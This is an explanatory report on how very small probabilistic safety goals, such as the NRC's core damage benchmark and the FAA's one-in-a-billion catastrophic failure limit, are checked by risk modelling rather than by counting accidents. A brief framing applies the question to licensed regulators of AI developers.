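# Checking safety goals stated as very small probabilities: nuclear plants, aircraft and licensed AI regulators

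## Safety goals stated as probabilities, and why counting accidents cannot check them

A probabilistic safety goal is a numerical limit on how often a harmful event may happen. Two of the best known come from nuclear power and aviation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, uses a benchmark of less than one core damage event in 10,000 years of reactor operation, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. A core damage event is an accident that severely damages the fuel. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that the commissioners left this figure out of their 1986 safety policy and adopted it as a "subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, applies its goal to failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures. Its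 guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), says that a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less.

Regulators usually learn how dangerous something is by counting how often it goes wrong, but a safe industry has almost no accidents to count. The FAA applies the 10⁻⁹ figure to "extremely improbable" failure conditions, which it defines as those not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. A design that meets the goal should therefore have no accidents, but a design that misses it by a wide margin may have none either. So regulators calculate the probability from a model of the system and compare the result with the goal.

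Some proposals would have governments license private bodies to regulate AI developers and judge those bodies by outcomes, which could include keeping the probability of a catastrophe below a set limit. Governments could not confirm that a regulator had met this limit by counting catastrophes, so they would have to rely on a calculation.

### What a clean record can prove

A *frequency* is a number of events per unit of exposure, such as a reactor-year or a flight hour. The frequency multiplied by the exposure gives the *expected number* of events. The NRC counts 94 operating reactors in the United States. (A 95th, Palisades in Michigan, had its fuel loaded but was still in cold shutdown at the end of November 2026.) Over 40 years those 94 reactors accumulate 3,760 reactor-years, so at a frequency of exactly 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year the expected number of core damage events is about 0.38. The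 *probability* of at least one event is a little lower, about 31%, because some possible histories contain two or more events. For a single reactor in a single year the two numbers are practically equal, so people in the field use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably without much harm.

*Attainment* means that the true frequency is at or below the goal. It is a fact about the plant or aircraft, whether or not anyone can establish it.

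What, then, does a spotless record establish? Suppose that events arrive independently at a constant rate λ, and that none has occurred in n units of exposure. The chance of such a record is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows. The 95% upper *confidence bound* is the value of λ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. (This is not quite the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. That statement also needs some prior opinion about the rate.)

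For the nuclear benchmark, 3/n must fall to 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The 94 American reactors would need about 320 years to accumulate that many. A single event in that time would raise the requirement to roughly 47,000 reactor-years, or 500 years. A fleet that meets the goal could also easily fail the test. Reactors exactly at the goal would average three events in 30,000 reactor-years and would pass only one time in twenty. Even a fleet ten times safer than the goal would fail about a quarter of the time.

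Checking the aviation goal would take 3 billion flight hours without the failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a probability of about 0.1 that a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour occurs at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total. Three billion hours is thirty times as much, and would check the goal for only one failure condition on one type of aircraft.

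Counting accidents can still show fairly quickly that an industry is far from its safety goal, though confirming that it has met the goal takes centuries. If the true core damage frequency were a hundred times the benchmark, 94 reactors would have about one core damage event a year. At ten times the benchmark, they would have about one a decade.

### Adding machines together

The figure of 320 years comes from counting 94 reactors running for one year as one reactor running for 94 years. This is valid if all the reactors have the same accident rate and that rate stays constant, but the NRC lists about 80 different designs among the 94.

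The difference matters because a pooled record bounds only the average rate. An average of 10⁻⁴ per year is compatible with 93 reactors that carry practically no risk and one that damages its core about once a century. The fleet's average would give little reassurance to people living near that one. The reactor's own history doesn't help much either, because 40 years without core damage give an upper bound of 3/40 per year, or one event in about 13 years, which is 750 times the benchmark.

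Accident records also become less useful as systems change. Over three centuries operators would replace equipment, rewrite procedures and retire every reactor now running, so the early decades of the record would describe machines that no longer existed. The problem is worse for software, because every correction produces a new program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and they see no way to trust a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. A program's reliability also depends on where it runs, and they know of no way to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another.

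A developer's earlier products can substitute only weakly for the missing record. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n. The probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2), so after ten successes in a row the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software. Littlewood and Strigini leave open, for example, whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

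### Testing software to one in a billion

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in software, partly because software does not wear out. A program either contains a design fault or it doesn't. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that one can still speak of a program's failure rate because its inputs are unpredictable and occasionally one triggers the fault.

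Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, assume a constant probability of failure per input, which leads to the same mathematics as the 3/n bound. Their example is a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a 10-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and it means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester with one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait is 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also weak evidence. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system at 5%, and the risk of accepting one ten times worse at 1%, the tester must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

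Littlewood and Strigini then try a shortcut. Engineers can record how a program improves as they remove its bugs, then project the trend forward. In one experiment the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. The mission requirement is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The projected trend reaches that level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. They explain that testing first finds the faults that cause the most failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves the program less.

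Littlewood and Strigini derive their own limit from what an observer can reasonably believe. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for t hours without failing, their analysis gives exactly even odds that it will run for another t hours. An observer who wants even odds of 10⁹ hours without failure must therefore watch 10⁹ such hours first. A strong prior opinion shortens the wait, but the observer's confidence then comes mostly from that opinion. Someone who wants even odds of 10⁶ hours and will test for only 1,000 must more or less have believed in the 10⁶ beforehand. They conclude that engineers might well build a system that achieves 10⁻⁹, but would not know it until the system had seen a very great deal of use.

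Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the basic message but revised some details. Cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, but leaves doubt about whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also denied having proposed a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system. In Butler and Finelli's figures, for example, a system that takes one input a day and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input would need only 1.3 years of testing, though flight controls take ten inputs a second or more. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantification works in at least one meaningful case and probably not in all.

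### Building a rare event out of commoner ones

One way around the difficulty is to require less reliability from any single part. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A claim of that level of reliability can be tested, because 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support it. Separate protection provides the rest of the plant's safety.

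The frequency of a rare accident can be calculated from the frequencies of more common events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous fault starts once in ten reactor-years, and that it damages the core only if two safeguards both fail, each of which fails once in 100 demands. The frequency of core damage is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Checking that by counting would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. Estimating the fault frequency and the two failure rates takes only some decades of operating logs and a few hundred tests of each safeguard. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does this on a large scale by listing the accident sequences, giving each a frequency and adding them up.

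A regulator who accepts the result has checked a model, and the goal has become a target for the model's output. Whether the check is evidence about the plant depends on the model.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the second safeguard still works 99 times in 100 when the first has failed. If one in ten of the first safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as a flood or the failure of a shared power supply, the answer rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁴. Testing each safeguard separately will not reveal these shared causes.

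Butler and Finelli show how easily a test can miss such a dependence. Three teams write three versions of a program, and the computer uses the majority's output. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, some 300 times as often, a test lasting a century would still most likely record no joint failure, and the testers would believe that the versions fail independently. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli find the assumption of independence reasonable for electronic units with separate housings and power supplies, but note that nobody can test it there either.

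The list of sequences must also be complete, or at least anything missing must be small compared with the total. Littlewood and Strigini observe that analysts often derive the model from the design, so it leaves out the designer's mistakes. The input numbers must describe the parts as people actually install, maintain and use them. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital systems for aircraft, turns part of this into a rule that engineers should build the system so that its reliability does not depend directly on a quantity nobody can determine accurately.

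### Chance and lack of knowledge

Safety goals stated as probabilities involve two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance: even if a reactor's core damage frequency really is 10⁻⁴, further study of that reactor cannot settle whether the accident will happen this year. The second, called "epistemic" uncertainty, is about whether the frequency is 10⁻⁴, and study can help reduce it.

A single probability doesn't show how uncertain analysts are about a reactor design. Suppose they know that one design's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ per year, but think another's is equally likely to be practically zero or 2 × 10⁻⁴. Averaged over these possibilities, a reactor of either design has a 10⁻⁴ chance of core damage next year. The first design meets the 10⁻⁴ benchmark, but the second has a 50% chance of missing it by a factor of two, in which case every reactor of that design would miss it.

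The NRC's commissioners chose to compare averages of this kind with their goals. Their 1986 policy adds that an average does not remove the need to understand the uncertainties behind it, several of which it attributes to a lack of experience with severe accidents. Littlewood and Strigini later decided that their own paper most needed rewriting in its treatment of uncertainty. In 2011 they wrote that nobody ever knows for certain that a system's failure probability is below some tiny value, so they would put far more weight on how confident anyone can be in the claim.

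## How a reactor's core damage frequency is calculated and set against the goal

The core damage benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is a proxy for the harm that reactor accidents do to people, which the NRC's commissioners set out to limit in their 1986 policy. That harm is much harder to calculate than the chance of damaging the fuel, so NRC staff later settled on figures for the plant itself that analysts could compute with more confidence.

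### From public health to the plant

Reactor regulation began without numerical probability goals. Under the older approach, called "deterministic" by the NRC (1995), the regulator picks a set of challenges to safety, such as a broken pipe, and decides how the plant must respond to them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supplied a way to calculate accident frequencies, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 the NRC promised an explicit policy on safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), independent experts who advise the commissioners, drafted a first trial set of goals in 1980.

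The 1986 policy contains two goals in words. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society should be no worse than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks. Nobody can calculate whether a risk is "significant", so the commissioners added two numerical health objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
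- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

According to the NRC's history of the goals, the commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people living nearby would have no special cause for concern, though they did not regard every risk above it as significant. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual conversions as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year for cancer death. These imply that each year an average American has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer.

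Checking a plant against these objectives takes three stages of analysis, described in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Practice for Level 3 Probabilistic Safety Assessments*. Level 1 gives the frequency of core damage. Level 2 follows the accident into the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and estimates how much radioactive material escapes and how often. Level 3 estimates the harm to people outside. This estimate depends on the wind, how quickly residents leave and how many cancers a given dose causes, so it adds a good deal of uncertainty to that already in the first two levels.

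In practice the NRC mostly stops before Level 3. It uses core damage frequency (CDF) together with large early release frequency (LERF), the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have evacuated. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), William Travers, then the NRC's most senior staff official, gave two reasons for using LERF: it avoids the uncertainties of Level 3, and it depends on things the plant's operator controls.

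NRC staff used results from existing PRAs to choose a LERF guideline of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, as the value that would ensure the objective on prompt deaths was met without being needlessly strict. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years and has at most a 5% chance of killing an average person within a mile, that person's yearly risk is no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷. The 1986 policy had suggested a limit of 10⁻⁶ for any "large release" but never defined the term. By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop trying to define it.

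The figure of 10⁻⁴ for core damage was derived less strictly, and it partly reflects what the ACRS thought analysts could demonstrate. The ACRS proposed the figure in 1980 for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and accidents with several failures at once, so it wanted a separate limit on the chance that a melted core leads to a large release. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed the same figure for core damage so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be built.

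The health objectives cover only deaths. A plant could meet both even if the chance of an accident that killed few people but forced a region's population to leave for decades was high enough to matter. Travers's staff declined to propose a goal for contaminated land in 2000, partly because the available models predicted contamination poorly. After Fukushima, most members of the ACRS wanted the NRC to explore changing its framework to give economic damage more weight, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their cost-benefit guidance. The core damage benchmark covers some of this gap because it includes every accident that severely damages the fuel, whatever the consequences outside the plant.

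### Calculating the frequency for one plant

A PRA starts with a list of *initiating events*, which disturb normal operation and require the plant to shut down and cool itself. They include leaks, equipment breakdowns, fires, floods and earthquakes. Analysts take the frequencies of common events from operating records. A large pipe rupture may never have happened at any comparable plant, so they estimate its frequency from engineering calculations and expert judgement.

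Take a plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reactor shuts down automatically, but the fuel continues to produce heat and the pumps that cool it need electricity. An *event tree* follows what could happen next. It splits into two branches at each safeguard, one for success and one for failure:

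1. Backup generators start and supply the pumps. They fail to do so with probability 0.002. The plant therefore loses all its main power 0.03 × 0.002 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year.
2. If the generators fail, batteries keep some equipment going for a few hours while people try to restore power. They fail to restore it in time with probability 0.1.

The branch where everything fails has a frequency of 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. On the other branches, the core survives if the rest of the cooling equipment works, which a full event tree would also check.

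The 0.002 comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that can cause it. Suppose the plant has two generators and either is enough. Each has a 0.005 chance of not starting, a 0.015 chance of stopping too soon and a 0.01 chance of being out of service for maintenance, for a total of 0.03. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 gives 0.0009. Plant rules forbid taking both generators out of service together, so the analyst subtracts that combination (0.01 × 0.01), leaving 0.0008.

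The analyst must then add *common-cause failures*, in which one cause, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on both machines, could disable both generators. If 6% of the failures to start or keep running affect both machines, this adds 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012 and brings the total to 0.002. Shared causes now account for more than half of the total, even though they cause only 6% of each generator's failures.

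Failure rates such as the 0.005 usually combine the industry's record with the plant's own, because one plant has too few failures for a good estimate and the industry's record may not describe that plant well. Analysts start from the industry's figure and adjust it with the plant's experience. If they give the industry's record the weight of 2 failures in 500 starts, and this plant's generators have failed once in 100 starts, the combined estimate is 3 in 600, or 0.005. Analysts have to judge how much weight to give the industry's record.

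Human error is harder to estimate, because crews almost never face the emergencies in question. Analysts begin with a basic error rate for a type of task, often taken from simulators or expert opinion. They then adjust it for how much time the crew has, how clear the instruments and procedures are, and how much the crew has practised. They must also allow for one mistake leading to another, since operators who have misunderstood what is happening are likely to get the next step wrong as well.

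The last step is to add up the sequences. For this plant the sum might be:

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | What else must go wrong | Probability | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.03 | Backup power fails, and nobody restores power in time | 0.0002 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small leak of reactor coolant | 0.002 | Pumps fail, or operators do not switch them to a new source of water | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
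| Loss of the normal water supply to the steam generators | 0.1 | Emergency supply fails (0.0001), and operators do not cool the core by other means (0.2) | 0.00002 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fire in a cable room | 0.001 | Fire disables both sets of safety equipment (0.1), and operators cannot control the plant from elsewhere (0.1) | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Strong earthquake | 0.0002 | Shaking destroys both power and cooling | 0.04 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
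| **Total** | | | | **3 × 10⁻⁵** |

A real PRA has thousands of such combinations, and software discards those too rare to affect the total. The total here is a little under a third of the benchmark. The table also shows where improvements would help most. A third generator could at best remove the 6 × 10⁻⁶ in the top row, while better fire barriers in the cable room could remove more than that.

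The same plant's risk can also be compared with the health objectives. If the containment fails early in 5% of core damage accidents, LERF is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If such a release has a 2% chance of killing an average person within a mile, that person's risk is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per year, about a seventeenth of the objective. The 2% is the least certain number in this calculation, and comparing CDF and LERF with their own guidelines doesn't require it.

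### Comparing the result with the goal

To find the mean that the NRC compares with its benchmark, analysts enter each input as a range of possible values. A computer then draws from these ranges thousands of times and recalculates the core damage frequency each time. A few very high results usually pull up the average. Suppose that half the results fall below 10⁻⁵ and one in twenty falls above 10⁻⁴. If they follow the lognormal curve that analysts commonly use, the mean is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the middle value. Using the mean therefore makes some allowance for the chance that the frequency is higher than expected. The plant in this example still passes, because its mean is well below the benchmark of 10⁻⁴, even though its analysts estimate a 5% chance that the true frequency is above it.

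Operators mostly use these numbers when they want to change something. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, explains how a company can use a PRA to support a change to its licence. The guide has limits for the increase in risk as well as for the total:

- If the change adds less than 10⁻⁶ per year to CDF, the NRC will normally consider it without asking for the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴.
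- If it adds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the company must show that the total is below 10⁻⁴.
- If it adds more than 10⁻⁵, the NRC will not normally consider it.

The limits for LERF are all ten times lower. A company must also show that the change complies with existing regulations and keeps several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and that someone will monitor its effects.

Suppose the company wants to do more generator maintenance while the reactor is running, so that each generator is out of service 2% of the time instead of 1%. The chance that both are unavailable rises from 0.002 to 0.0024, and the frequency of the grid-loss sequence rises from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. The increase of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is just above the lowest limit of 10⁻⁶, so the company must show that its total is below 10⁻⁴, which it can easily do. If the analyst had estimated the chance of not restoring power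 at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the increase would have been slightly below that limit. The guide treats its boundaries as approximate for reasons like this.

An annual average also hides temporary peaks. While one generator is out of service, only the other is available, and it has a 0.02 chance of failing. The sequence then has a frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, ten times its original average. The NRC (1998) noted that the health objectives are annual averages too, and that risk can be substantially higher for short periods, such as when operators lower the water level during a shutdown. The ACRS had asked the NRC to consider such peaks, but its staff decided in 2000 that they were a detail of implementation and did not belong in the policy. The Dutch regulator does limit them, according to Gordon and colleagues, by not allowing the total frequency to exceed 10⁻⁴ per year at any moment.

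All of this relies on the PRA being good enough for the decision, and Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes how a company can show that it is. Two American engineering societies have written a standard with hundreds of requirements, on matters such as searching for initiating events and treating dependence between human errors. Experts who did not build the model compare it with the standard and list its shortcomings, which the company must resolve or show to be unimportant for the decision. NRC staff can rely on this peer review and concentrate on the assumptions that matter most, and they also have their own plant models. Reviewers can judge the quality of the work and find a missing accident sequence or a misused failure rate, but they can't directly confirm the calculated core damage frequency.

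### Goals and not limits

No American reactor operator has to prove that its reactor's CDF is below 10⁻⁴ to keep its licence. During a trial period that began in 1983, the NRC's commissioners barred the use of the goals in licensing and any argument about them in the agency's hearings. Under the final 1986 policy, the goals do not replace the regulations and cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision, though information developed from them may count as one factor. In 1990 the commissioners added that PRA results were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as "licensing standards or requirements".

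The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the agency's regulations. The safety goals are meant to test those regulations. The ACRS said in 1989 that the regulations are adequate if the plants built and run under them meet the goals as a group. A single plant can therefore exceed the benchmark and still be legal.

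The goals also limit the improvements the NRC can require. Once a plant provides adequate protection, the agency can generally impose further improvements only if they would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. Its staff use the core damage benchmark to help decide what is substantial, and a CDF reduction of 10⁻⁴ or more clearly qualifies. The plant in the example has a total CDF of only 3 × 10⁻⁵, so no improvement could reduce it by that much, although smaller reductions may also qualify. Travers described the goals as guidance on how far to go when proposing improvements, and as the level at which a plant is safe enough.

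In 1996 the ACRS recommended that the NRC derive guidelines for individual plants from the safety goals and make the core damage figure a fundamental goal, equal in standing to the health goals. Two years later it also raised the idea of an upper limit. Plants above the limit would have to act immediately, those between the limit and the goal would look for improvements worth their cost, and those below the goal would need to do nothing.

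The NRC discussed these ideas at a public workshop in November 1999 and found little support for revising the policy. Industry representatives objected that a fundamental core damage goal would in effect be a new and much stricter goal. Travers agreed that 10⁻⁴ could be more restrictive than the health objectives at most plants. The consumer group Public Citizen feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and it doubted that the PRAs of the time were valid.

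Travers proposed a compromise in which the NRC would make preventing severe core damage a qualitative goal and keep 10⁻⁴ as a subsidiary figure. He recommended against an upper limit because he thought existing rules already had a similar effect. In June 2000 the commissioners rejected the qualitative goal and told the staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Travers sent them a draft that did so in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001). They declined to issue it, preferring to wait for a larger revision. As of August 2025, the policy had not changed since 1986.

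In the meantime, Regulatory Guide 1.174 had brought in part of what the ACRS wanted. It compares individual plants' calculated frequencies with 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. If a plant is above either figure, the company should propose only changes that reduce that frequency or leave it the same. But the comparison applies only when a company requests a change on the basis of its PRA, so a plant with a high calculated frequency does not have to pass it if the company requests no such change.

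### Limits and targets in other countries

Some countries do set binding limits. Gordon and colleagues summarise a survey to which more than twenty national regulators and technical organisations contributed. It includes these criteria for core damage per reactor-year:

| Country | Existing reactors | New reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴, objective | No separate figure |
| Japan | 10⁻⁴, objective | No separate figure |
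| South Korea | 10⁻⁴, objective | 10⁻⁵, objective |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴, limit | 10⁻⁵, limit |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴, limit in law; 10⁻⁵, objective | No separate figure |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵, objective | 10⁻⁵, limit |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶, limit | 10⁻⁶, limit |

Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, although Swedish operators must choose and justify their own. Many countries expect new reactors to be ten times safer than old ones. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners praised American manufacturers for already aiming for 10⁻⁵ in new designs, but refused to make it a requirement.

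The United Kingdom sets targets for harm to people and has no figure for core damage. For a person outside the site, the yearly risk of death from the whole site has an upper level of 10⁻⁴ and an objective of 10⁻⁶. New facilities should at least meet the upper level, and the regulator generally spends no effort on improvements once a site is below the objective. This resembles the three regions that the ACRS proposed. The UK also has targets for an accident that kills 100 people, with an upper level of 10⁻⁵ per year and an objective of 10⁻⁷. The Dutch limit for accidents that kill n people is 10⁻³/n² per year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. For 100 deaths, the Dutch limit is 10⁻⁷, the same as the UK objective.

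These figures are hard to compare directly because countries include different things in the calculation. France's figure for new plants is 10⁻⁶ if hazards such as fires and earthquakes are left out, and 10⁻⁵ if they are included. Leaving the fire and the earthquake out of the example above would reduce the plant's total from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ without making the plant any safer. Countries also define a large release differently. Canada, Finland and Japan use a fixed quantity of radioactive caesium, while others use a description, such as a release that forces people to move away for a long time. Most criteria apply to a single reactor, but regulators took more interest in goals for whole sites after the Fukushima accident, which involved several reactors on one site.

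A target can also be too easy to meet. Muramatsu, Hirano and colleagues note that Japanese operators now calculate core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. A target of 10⁻⁴ gives these operators no reason to improve. The researchers worry that meeting it so easily could encourage complacency.

### American rules in late 2026

Core damage frequency is a measure for conventional reactors with solid fuel, and it has no obvious meaning when the fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. Regulators of newer designs have therefore returned towards measuring harm outside the plant. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an industry method in which the developer plots the frequency of each group of accident sequences against the radiation dose it would cause at the site boundary. The developer compares these points with a target line, and compares the combined risk from all the sequences with the two health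 objectives. The NRC cautioned that the line is not a regulatory limit.

The NRC then wrote a set of licensing rules, Part 53, around this kind of analysis and published it in March 2026. Part 53 is optional, so developers can still apply under either of two older sets of rules, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains. It keeps a fixed dose limit of 25 rem for the standard accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. For other events, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

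Applicants under Part 53 propose those metrics themselves, along with the targets and the method of assessing risk. The NRC therefore has to judge both the proposed standard and the applicant's calculation against it. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* adds that PRA, which had a mostly supporting role under the older rules, is now central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security.

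The older rules are also changing. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reform its regulations and speed up licensing. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. In September the NRC proposed broad changes to licensing and oversight that would also cover existing plants. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that one aim is to make more use of risk information.

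Neither proposal was final by October 22, when the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order. The new rule lets companies support their applications with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. On November 12 the NRC announced that it would also narrow the work of the ACRS, which had drafted the first safety goals 46 years earlier. The committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

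## How an aircraft system is shown to meet one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

A reactor's core damage frequency is a total for the whole plant, but aviation regulators apply the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all control over an aircraft's pitch. A large aircraft has many such conditions, and the manufacturer assesses each one separately against the same figure.

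### Where the figure comes from

The figure goes back to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on certifying Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA sets out the reasoning in an appendix to its 2024 guidance:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. Such hazards should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
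3. An aircraft has no more than 100 system failure conditions that could be catastrophic. If each gets an equal share of 10⁻⁷, the limit for each is 10⁻⁹.

Only the accident rate in the first step resembles a measurement, and the British authority rounded it to a power of ten. The 10% was a rough estimate. The Concorde standard had set 10⁻⁷ as the limit for all catastrophic failure conditions combined, but the authority found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. It therefore assumed 100 conditions and gave each a fixed share of the limit, which made the addition unnecessary.

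If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, its systems would cause catastrophes three times as often as the authority's intended total of 10⁻⁷. But most conditions may be far below their limit, and the total could then be much lower than 10⁻⁷. Checking each condition separately doesn't show whether the total is within 10⁻⁷. The result also depends a little on how the analyst defines the conditions, since splitting one into two doubles the probability allowed for it.

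The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the numbers have not changed since. Aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and the agency wanted to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more likely.

The regulation for large aircraft, section 25.1309, requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable". The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour appears only in the FAA's guidance, advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, and not in the law. A manufacturer may propose another way to comply. But calculation has long been central to the process. In the 1988 version of the circular, the FAA noted that manufacturers had to show compliance "primarily by analysis".

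The FAA revised the regulation in a final rule published in the Federal Register on August 27, 2024, and issued the current circular three days later. According to the rule's summary, reproduced in a database of the US standards agency NIST, the revision was meant to reduce risks that had already led to accidents and incidents, and risks from new flight control technology. It added a severity class that European regulators already used, and limits on failures that go unnoticed.

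### From a function to a required probability

The manufacturer begins with a *functional hazard assessment*. Its engineers list what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked wrongly. They can do this before anyone has designed the equipment in detail. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but its failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

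The engineers must also consider failures in combination, because several minor ones can be dangerous together. They then put each failure condition into a class according to its effects, allowing for the phase of flight, the weather and the crew's workload. The class determines how rare the condition must be:

| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
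| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or physical distress for passengers | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

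Each step up in severity from minor makes the limit 100 times stricter, so classing a catastrophic condition as hazardous weakens the requirement as much as a hundredfold error in the calculation would. Classification relies on engineering judgement, sometimes backed by tests or simulation, and the FAA wants manufacturers to discuss it with the agency early.

The FAA treats the probability limits as orders of magnitude, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit, and the agency may accept even higher probabilities in particular cases.

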